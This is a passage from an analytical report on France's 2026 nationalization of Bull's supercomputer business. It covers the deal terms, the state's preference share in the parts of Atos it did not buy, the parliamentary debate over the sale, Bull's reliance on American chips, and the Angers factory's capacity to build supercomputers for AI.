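Under the June terms, €50 million of the earn-outs depended on profitability in 2025 and was due at completion, while €60 million depended on profitability in 2026. Atos later decided to keep zData, a data consultancy, as well. According to Atos (2026), this reduced the earn-outs to €104 million and left the fixed part of the price unchanged. The 2026 state budget set aside €400 million for the purchase.

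In January 2026, while it still owned the business, Atos revived Bull as a brand name. Atos' *Bull* (2026) described the business as on the way to becoming "a private, independent company", even though the state was about to buy it outright.

Comparing the €620 million of 2014 with the €404 million of 2026 does not show whether Atos lost money or the state got a bargain, because the first is a price for shares, the second is an enterprise value, and they apply to different businesses. Atos bought 9,200 employees and €1,262 million of revenue, most of it from services. The state bought about 3,000 employees and €720 million of revenue, from supercomputers, servers, quantum computing and AI. Bull's old service and security businesses stayed in Atos, which had also spent twelve years reorganizing and investing in what it sold. Atos did not put a separate price on the supercomputers in 2014,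 so nobody can calculate its gain or loss on them from the published figures.

An independent expert appointed by Atos's board considered the June 2025 terms fair. Aurélien Saintoul, a left-wing deputy, was unconvinced. He told Zajdenweber in April 2026 that assets have no real market price if their owner needs the state's permission to sell them, and that €700 million was far from the value implied by Atos's share price. Zajdenweber replied that the agency had established the value through detailed audits and negotiation. Saintoul had a point about the missing market, but the €700 million he cited was the June 2024 offer, which covered three businesses. Trouvé also mistook that figure for the price of Bull when she compared it with the €1.8 billion that she said Airbus had proposed for a much wider set of activities.

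### What stayed in Atos

After the sale Atos had about 61,000 employees and annual revenue of €7.2 billion, mostly from services. It runs France's online health record and the computer systems behind the national tax website. It also kept Mission-Critical Systems and Cybersecurity Products. Trouvé said Atos's remaining sensitive work included command systems for the Rafale fighter aircraft and the army's Scorpion programme. Zajdenweber would not confirm individual items in public. Atos had sold another sensitive business, Worldgrid, to the French engineering company Alten in November 2024. Worldgrid makes control systems for nuclear power stations.

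The state protects part of what remains with a preference share, which under French law carries special rights written into the company's statutes. The state obtained these rights in return for a €50 million loan in April 2024, when Atos urgently needed cash. The two sides discussed the share that spring and signed the agreement on 26 June. Atos's subsidiary Bull SA completed the arrangement by issuing the share on 8 November.

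Atos needs the state's approval to sell a sensitive asset or admit an outside investor to a strategic subsidiary. If the state refuses, it can buy the asset itself or choose another buyer. It can also veto transfers of intellectual property and any move of Bull SA's headquarters abroad. It has a non-voting observer on the board, whose members must all be French citizens living in France.

The state bought Bull SAS, which makes the supercomputers. Bull SA is a separate company that belongs to Atos and holds most of that group's remaining sensitive activities, many of them in a subsidiary called Avantix. Zajdenweber called the name Bull SA a pure historical legacy, and in June 2026 Atos renamed the company Eviden Holding France. Trouvé confused the two companies in a parliamentary hearing, placing the supercomputers in Bull SA. Her final report repeats the error in one passage and corrects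 it in a footnote.

The preference share does not cover Atos's services to the public administration, or two or three defence contracts that other subsidiaries carry out. A separate security agreement with the defence procurement agency covers those contracts. Officials from the agency chair a committee that follows the sensitive work, but they have no vote in the company's decisions.

Atos's debts can interfere with these arrangements, as they did in 2025. The procurement agency recommended that Atos group more of its defence work in Avantix, and Atos prepared to transfer about a hundred employees on 1 January 2026 but then suspended the plan. According to the CGT trade union, managers told staff representatives that "finance and the creditors" had not agreed. Philippe Salle, Atos's chief executive, denied that creditors were involved. He said that contracts would have to move from a company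 that had pledged its assets to lenders to one that had not, and that Atos had to respect a 2024 agreement.

These accounts differ less than they seem to. Lenders can constrain a company through the restrictions in a loan agreement without contacting its chief executive. The state can stop Atos from selling a defence business to a buyer it objects to, but the preference share did not enable it to complete a reorganization that its own procurement agency favoured.

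### The argument over buying only part of Atos

Trouvé questioned the officials again on 6 May 2026, in a public hearing published as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). She called Atos an industrial fiasco and described its break-up as a "dépeçage progressif" (gradual dismemberment). She thought the whole group might have competed with the large American technology companies, and that France should have supported it as the United States and China support their own companies. Saintoul welcomed the nationalization of Bull, so the two sides disagreed mainly about the parts of Atos that the state had not bought.

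Zajdenweber denied that the state had taken part in a dismemberment. He said the state's analysis had found no real synergies between Bull and the rest of Atos, so separating them would harm neither. He was defending a deal that his own agency had negotiated, but Atos's 2014 announcement partly supports him, because the savings it promised had little to do with supercomputers. Trouvé pointed out that Airbus had wanted a wider group of businesses. Zajdenweber answered in April that Atos had already begun to split itself in two, and Airbus had naturally looked at the part being separated.

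The employment figures also complicate the charge of dismemberment. Atos had 122,110 employees in 2019, 91,600 in June 2024 and 61,000 in March 2026. About half the decline came before the creditors took their shares. Worldgrid and Bull together had about 3,500 employees, about a ninth of the decline since June 2024. Atos was shrinking for other reasons, and keeping the supercomputers would not have stopped the decline. Emmanuel Mandon, who chaired the inquiry, distanced himself from its report in his foreword, writing that it followed a logic of denunciation.

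Officials' stronger argument against nationalizing the whole group was that public money would have gone to its creditors. If a group's businesses are worth €3 billion and it owes €5 billion, its creditors can expect to recover €3 billion and its shares are worthless. If the state then puts in €1 billion of new capital, the creditors can expect €4 billion and the state's shares are still worthless. The European Commission had reasoned in much the same way about Bull's debts in 1994.

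The argument was weaker after October 2024, because creditors had by then exchanged nearly €3 billion of their claims for shares. Saintoul had proposed nationalizing Atos for €270 million, and acknowledged that the state would also have taken on its debts. The debts still exceeded €3.5 billion after the restructuring, according to the Assemblée nationale's report. Another deputy, Élisa Martin, asked whether the state should have taken on some of this debt to keep the businesses out of foreign ownership. Cheremetinski replied that the condition of public finances ruled it out.

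Buying Bull also put money into a heavily indebted group. Under Atos's loan agreements, Trouvé wrote, any sale of assets triggers an early repayment to creditors. But the state received a working business in return, and the creditors lost their claim on it. Saintoul asked whether the state could have let Atos fail and taken the strategic businesses without paying the creditors. Zajdenweber answered that anyone can buy assets from a company, but the proceeds belong to the company. Waiting for a bankruptcy might have lowered the price, but at the risk of losing engineers and customers.

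The case for buying only Bull depends on how easily France could replace Atos in its other work. Patrick Pailloux, the head of defence procurement, told the inquiry that if Atos failed, his agency could find other French suppliers for the company's remaining defence work within a reasonable time. The state did not think it could replace the supercomputers. Trouvé doubted that anyone could replace military command systems quickly in a crisis, and unions reported that systems and security engineers were already leaving Atos for companies such as Thales and Capgemini. Trouvé recommended nationalizing Mission-Critical Systems and the cybersecurity activities as well as Bull.

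Her concern about staff is the more serious objection to relying on a preference share. The share lets the state block a sale, but not make an indebted owner raise salaries or invest. The government seems to regard the arrangement as temporary. Zajdenweber said that these businesses should eventually leave Atos, though not for state ownership, and that the state would intervene if they were in danger. In November 2024 Atos was willing to commit to a formal sale process for them. Salle has since decided to keep them, and the process is suspended.

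The state has been less specific about its plans for Bull. Zajdenweber told deputies that his agency acts only when there is no capable and willing private shareholder, and that several private projects to buy a wider group of businesses had failed. That explains why the state bought Bull, and it could also justify a sale if a suitable French buyer appeared. But on the day of the purchase, Bull (2026) described the state as an "actionnaire public de long terme" (long-term public shareholder), and none of the three ministers who made statements for the announcement mentioned a future sale.

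## What state ownership of Bull controls in supercomputing and AI

France bought a company that designs whole supercomputers but does not make the chips that do the calculating. This division is clearest in JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer, which Bull built at the Jülich research centre in western Germany. According to TOP500's *JUPITER Booster*, it came fifth in both the June and November 2026 TOP500 rankings of the world's fastest supercomputers.

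### Who makes the parts

JUPITER's main section fills about 125 racks, which are cabinets of circuit boards with shared power and cooling. The racks hold 5,884 nodes, each a separate computer with four Nvidia GH200 "superchips" that combine an accelerator with a general-purpose processor. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026), a paper about an AI model trained partly on JUPITER, gives the total as 23,536 superchips.

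Bull designed the racks and the liquid cooling, and assembled the system. The American company Nvidia designed nearly everything on the boards. *JUPITER* (von St. Vieth, 2025), a talk given at a conference in Paris, describes the main board as "All NVIDIA, except the BMC". The BMC is a small chip that monitors the hardware. Nvidia also supplied the network and much of the basic software, and IBM supplied the storage.

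Bull has changed two of these suppliers for LUMI-AI, the machine it is to deliver to Finland in 2027.

| Part | JUPITER | LUMI-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Racks, cooling and integration | Bull | Bull |
| Accelerators | Nvidia (US) | AMD (US) |
| General-purpose processors | Nvidia (US) | AMD (US) |
| Network | Nvidia (US) | Bull, with Nokia (Finland) |
| Storage | IBM (US) | IBM (US) |

Owning Bull gives the state control of a valuable networking technology, BXI, which Bull (2026) describes as the only European technology of its kind. When thousands of accelerators train one AI model, each does part of the calculation and then exchanges results with the others before the next step, so a slow network leaves expensive chips idle.

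Bull is also good at cooling. In June 2026 it reported that it had built the world's three most energy-efficient supercomputers and 59 of the 500 fastest (Bull, 2026). The efficiency comes partly from the Nvidia chips that all three machines use.

Bull's executives have said that European-made components account for 70% of the machines they are building, up from between 20% and 30% five years ago (*French supercomputer maker Bull doubles output to boost Europe's AI ambitions*, Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News, 2026). It is unclear whether the 70% is a share of the parts or of their cost. A share of cost would be surprising, since accelerators usually make up most of the price of an AI system. Either way, the machines still depend on components made outside Europe.

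ParTec, the German firm that built JUPITER in a consortium with Bull, went further and called the system "primarily fueled by European research and development work". ParTec contributed the system's modular design, but its description gave little credit to Nvidia's work and relied on a European processor that had not yet arrived.

That processor is Rhea1, from the French company SiPearl. The Next Platform's *Peeling The Covers Off Germany’s Exascale “Jupiter” Supercomputer* reports that Jülich planned a second, smaller section of JUPITER with more than 1,300 nodes, each with two Rhea1 chips. SiPearl announced a delay in 2024, and Jülich was still waiting for the chip in 2025. JUPITER reached exascale in November 2025 using only Nvidia's chips.

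Even if Rhea1 had arrived on time, it would have reduced Europe's dependence only slightly. It is a general-purpose processor and cannot replace an accelerator. The British company Arm designed its cores, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the chip, as well as the Nvidia and AMD accelerators.

### What an owner can and cannot secure

As Bull's owner, the French state can keep assembly and testing in France and decide who sees the plans of a machine intended for nuclear weapons work. It can also prevent a sale or closure that would disperse the company's 800 research and development engineers (Bull, 2026). France could not replace them quickly, even if it had all the chips it wanted.

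The state has no comparable control over the supply of accelerators. American export law applies to advanced American chips even after they leave the United States, so Washington can require a licence to send them to a particular country or to re-export a machine that contains them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 allies, including France, Germany and Finland, almost unrestricted access to advanced chips, but limited how many Poland, Estonia and the Czech Republic could import. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply with it.

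State ownership of Bull would have made no difference under that rule, because its limits depended on where the chips were going and where the buyer had its headquarters. Poland, Estonia and the Czech Republic are among the countries paying for LUMI-AI in Finland. They could still have used it there, but would have had more trouble installing a similar machine at home.

If Washington did cut off supplies, existing machines would keep working. France would lose access to the next generation of chips and would gradually find it harder to get spare parts and software updates. It could protect itself for a few years by storing spare accelerators, which it can do without owning Bull.

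The United States is unlikely to cut off supplies to France completely, though French officials can cite the export refusals of the 1960s as a precedent. Emmanuel Le Roux, Bull's chief executive, instead told Reuters that the United States stopped supplying the atomic energy commission in the 1980s and that France then turned to Bull. His account simplifies the history considerably, since the commission bought its large weapons-simulation computer of 2001 from the American firm Compaq and only ordered the next one from Bull.

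### Four public purchases

EuroHPC, an EU body that funds supercomputers jointly with member states, bought JUPITER under a €273 million contract. The whole project, including several years of operation, was worth about €500 million. EuroHPC owns the machine, which is Europe's fastest supercomputer, so France did not gain any control over who uses it by buying Bull, its builder. The French cloud company OVHcloud and Domyn, a company backed by the European Commission, are each trying to train a large AI model on JUPITER. Both depend on EuroHPC and Jülich for computing time, as they would have if Atos had kept Bull.

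EuroHPC is also buying LUMI-AI from Bull for €387.8 million. It will pay half, and a consortium of Finland, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland will pay the rest. Bull expects the machine to have ten times the AI capacity of LUMI, the site's current supercomputer, which was supplied by the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Bull has therefore displaced an American competitor in Finland, where there is no French industry to protect.

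Le Roux said that Bull had won 15 of EuroHPC's 18 tenders, against competitors including HPE. This is much stronger evidence that Bull is competitive than CII's sales to French ministries were for CII in the 1970s, because other governments help pay and help choose the supplier. But EuroHPC's rules require its tenders to address supply-chain security, which may help a European bidder.

The third machine, Alice Recoque, is named after a French computer scientist who designed a successful minicomputer at CII. It will be Europe's second exascale system, at an atomic energy commission computing centre near Paris. The French government and the EU are paying €554 million. That figure must cover more than Bull's contract, because Reuters called the smaller LUMI-AI deal Bull's biggest contract ever. Delivery begins at the end of 2026, and EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong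 position in global rankings* (2026) gives 2027 as the expected date for the system. Even with a French site, French public money and a French builder, the buyers had to choose American accelerators, from AMD, to get a machine of this class. The plans also include a section with SiPearl's next processor, Rhea2.

The French defence ministry went to an American company for the system as well. In autumn 2024 the French press reported that it had chosen HPE and the telephone operator Orange over Atos to supply a classified AI supercomputer. That November the state made an offer for the Atos business that had lost the contract. The two decisions had different aims. A ministry that needs computing power soon has reason to take the best offer, while the state's shareholding agency was trying to preserve a supplier for the nuclear deterrent. But the ministry's choice weakens the claim that confidential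 military computing requires a French manufacturer. The ministry evidently thought it could protect its secrets on an HPE machine by controlling the site, the staff and external connections.

### How much the Angers factory can build

Bull calls its Angers factory the only industrial site in Europe able to assemble supercomputers on a large scale. HPE announced in 2022 that it would build supercomputers at Kutná Hora in the Czech Republic, which may contradict Bull's claim.

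The reconstruction of the Angers site costs €80 million and will continue until 2028. The new production building raised capacity from 6 racks a month to 12, and Bull says it could reach 24 in 2027. The French state, its environment agency and the region are contributing about €2.9 million in subsidies, under 4% of the cost. The project began in late 2024, according to *Supercalcul et IA* (2026) by the local development agency, ALDEV. Atos still owned Bull then, so the expansion cannot be credited to state ownership.

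Bull needed the extra capacity. Alice Recoque alone has 94 racks, which would take nearly 16 months to build at the old rate and 8 at the new one. Bull's executives said they could not have built it alongside LUMI-AI in the old factory.

JUPITER's figures allow a rough conversion of racks into accelerators. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (2025) describes a one-rack, 48-node test version of the machine. With four accelerators per node, a rack holds 192. Dividing JUPITER's 5,884 nodes by 48 gives about 123 racks, close to the 125 in von St. Vieth's presentation. Twelve such racks a month would come to 12 × 12 × 192 = 27,648 accelerators a year.

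For comparison, the developer Crusoe designed the eight buildings of OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, to hold up to 50,000 Nvidia accelerators each, or 400,000 in total. It planned to finish them in 2026.

| Racks a month | Accelerators a year | Years to build 400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (before October 2026) | 13,824 | 29 |
| 12 (now) | 27,648 | 14 |
| 24 (possible in 2027) | 55,296 | 7 |

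The estimate assumes that the factory works at full capacity and that all its racks are as dense as JUPITER's. Newer racks may hold more or fewer accelerators, and each accelerator will be faster. These changes could alter the estimate by a factor of two or three, which would not close the gap. The gap in electricity is also large. JUPITER draws about 16 megawatts in the TOP500 test, while the Abilene site has a planned capacity of 1,200 megawatts.

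JUPITER's fifth place in the TOP500 is a poor guide to Europe's position in AI. The ranking measures how fast a machine solves a large set of equations with high-precision numbers, and it only includes systems whose owners submit a result, which most companies with the largest AI data centres do not do. The November 2026 list had the fewest new systems in 33 years, which *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) attributes to AI data centres taking up the new hardware.

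Bull is trying to grow faster with the help of Foxconn, also known as Hon Hai, a Taiwanese company that assembles servers for Nvidia and iPhones for Apple. Under an agreement that Bull (2026) announced on 1 June, Foxconn will manufacture AI systems at Pardubice in the Czech Republic, and Bull will do the final assembly and testing at Angers. The partners expect to invest more than €120 million in France initially, but have not said how they will divide this amount.

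Foxconn is by far the larger partner. Its revenue in August 2026 was about $29.1 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia partner Hon Hai's sales climb 52%*), and its average daily revenue that month exceeded Bull's revenue for all of 2025.

The first product will be the Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia designed as a complete rack with 72 accelerators and its own internal network. Bull will sell it under the Bull brand, along with software and services (Bull, 2026). This gives Bull a product for cloud companies that want standard Nvidia equipment quickly. But Bull will supply less of its own technology in this part of the market, where demand is highest, than it does in a machine such as LUMI-AI.

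### The argument over sovereignty

French ministers presented the purchase of Bull as a matter of technological sovereignty, and speakers at the opening of the Angers factory described it in the same terms. If sovereignty means being able to act without another country's permission, they are only partly right. France can decide by itself whether to keep a team that builds and maintains supercomputers and whom that team works for, but it still needs American permission, usually tacit, for the accelerators.

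Bull has acknowledged the problem in its own announcements. In June it cited estimates that Europe has about 8% of the world's semiconductor manufacturing capacity and less than 5% of several important AI infrastructure markets. Bull's customers differ over how much the Foxconn agreement will help. Arnaud Bertrand of the French cloud company Outscale said it set a new standard for an "end-to-end" European supply chain. That claim is hard to accept when the chips are designed in America and manufactured in Taiwan. Damien Lucas, the head of Outscale's competitor Scaleway, more cautiously called Bull's servers a "more European" alternative.

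Lucas also said that Scaleway wanted immunity from foreign laws that reach into Europe. For customers' data, that immunity depends mainly on who runs the cloud service. American authorities can demand data from an American cloud company even if it stores the data in France, but a French operator does not become subject to such a demand merely because it bought Nvidia chips. Buying from Bull therefore has little effect on the immunity of customers' data.

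Bull still depends on the United States for accelerators, as critics say, but the purchase has some value. Bull can build with either Nvidia's or AMD's chips, which gives it some bargaining power over prices and delivery dates. Switching to AMD would not let it escape a decision by the American government, however, because both suppliers are subject to the same law. If a competitive European accelerator appears, Europe will also need a company like Bull that can put thousands of them into a working machine, and recreating such a company would be slow and expensive.

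Other critics expect the state to manage Bull badly and can point to the company's losses in the 1980s and 1990s, while supporters can point to record orders in 2026. Both are little evidence of how the state manages Bull now, because it has owned the company for eight months and inherited the factory project and most of the technology. Private orders will be a better test of its management than public ones. Airbus opened Bull supercomputers in Toulouse and Hamburg this year that tripled its simulation capacity, but the largest contracts still come from governments and the EU.

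The Plan Calcul, an obvious precedent for people who doubt that Europe can build its own AI industry by public decision, applies more closely to a European rival to Nvidia than to Bull. CII had to develop and sell a full range of computers against IBM. A rival to Nvidia would face a similar task, since customers have built their software around Nvidia's products, as they had around IBM's. Bull's task is narrower because it can win a tender for a supercomputer without persuading the rest of the market to abandon Nvidia.

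Bull's present position is closer to its position after nationalization, when most of its products came from the United States and it also sold NEC's largest computers. Bull now designs most of the system around the American chips in its supercomputers, but selling Nvidia's NVL72 racks is more like selling NEC's computers. If such racks come to dominate Bull's sales, the state will own a company that mainly assembles and services another firm's machines.
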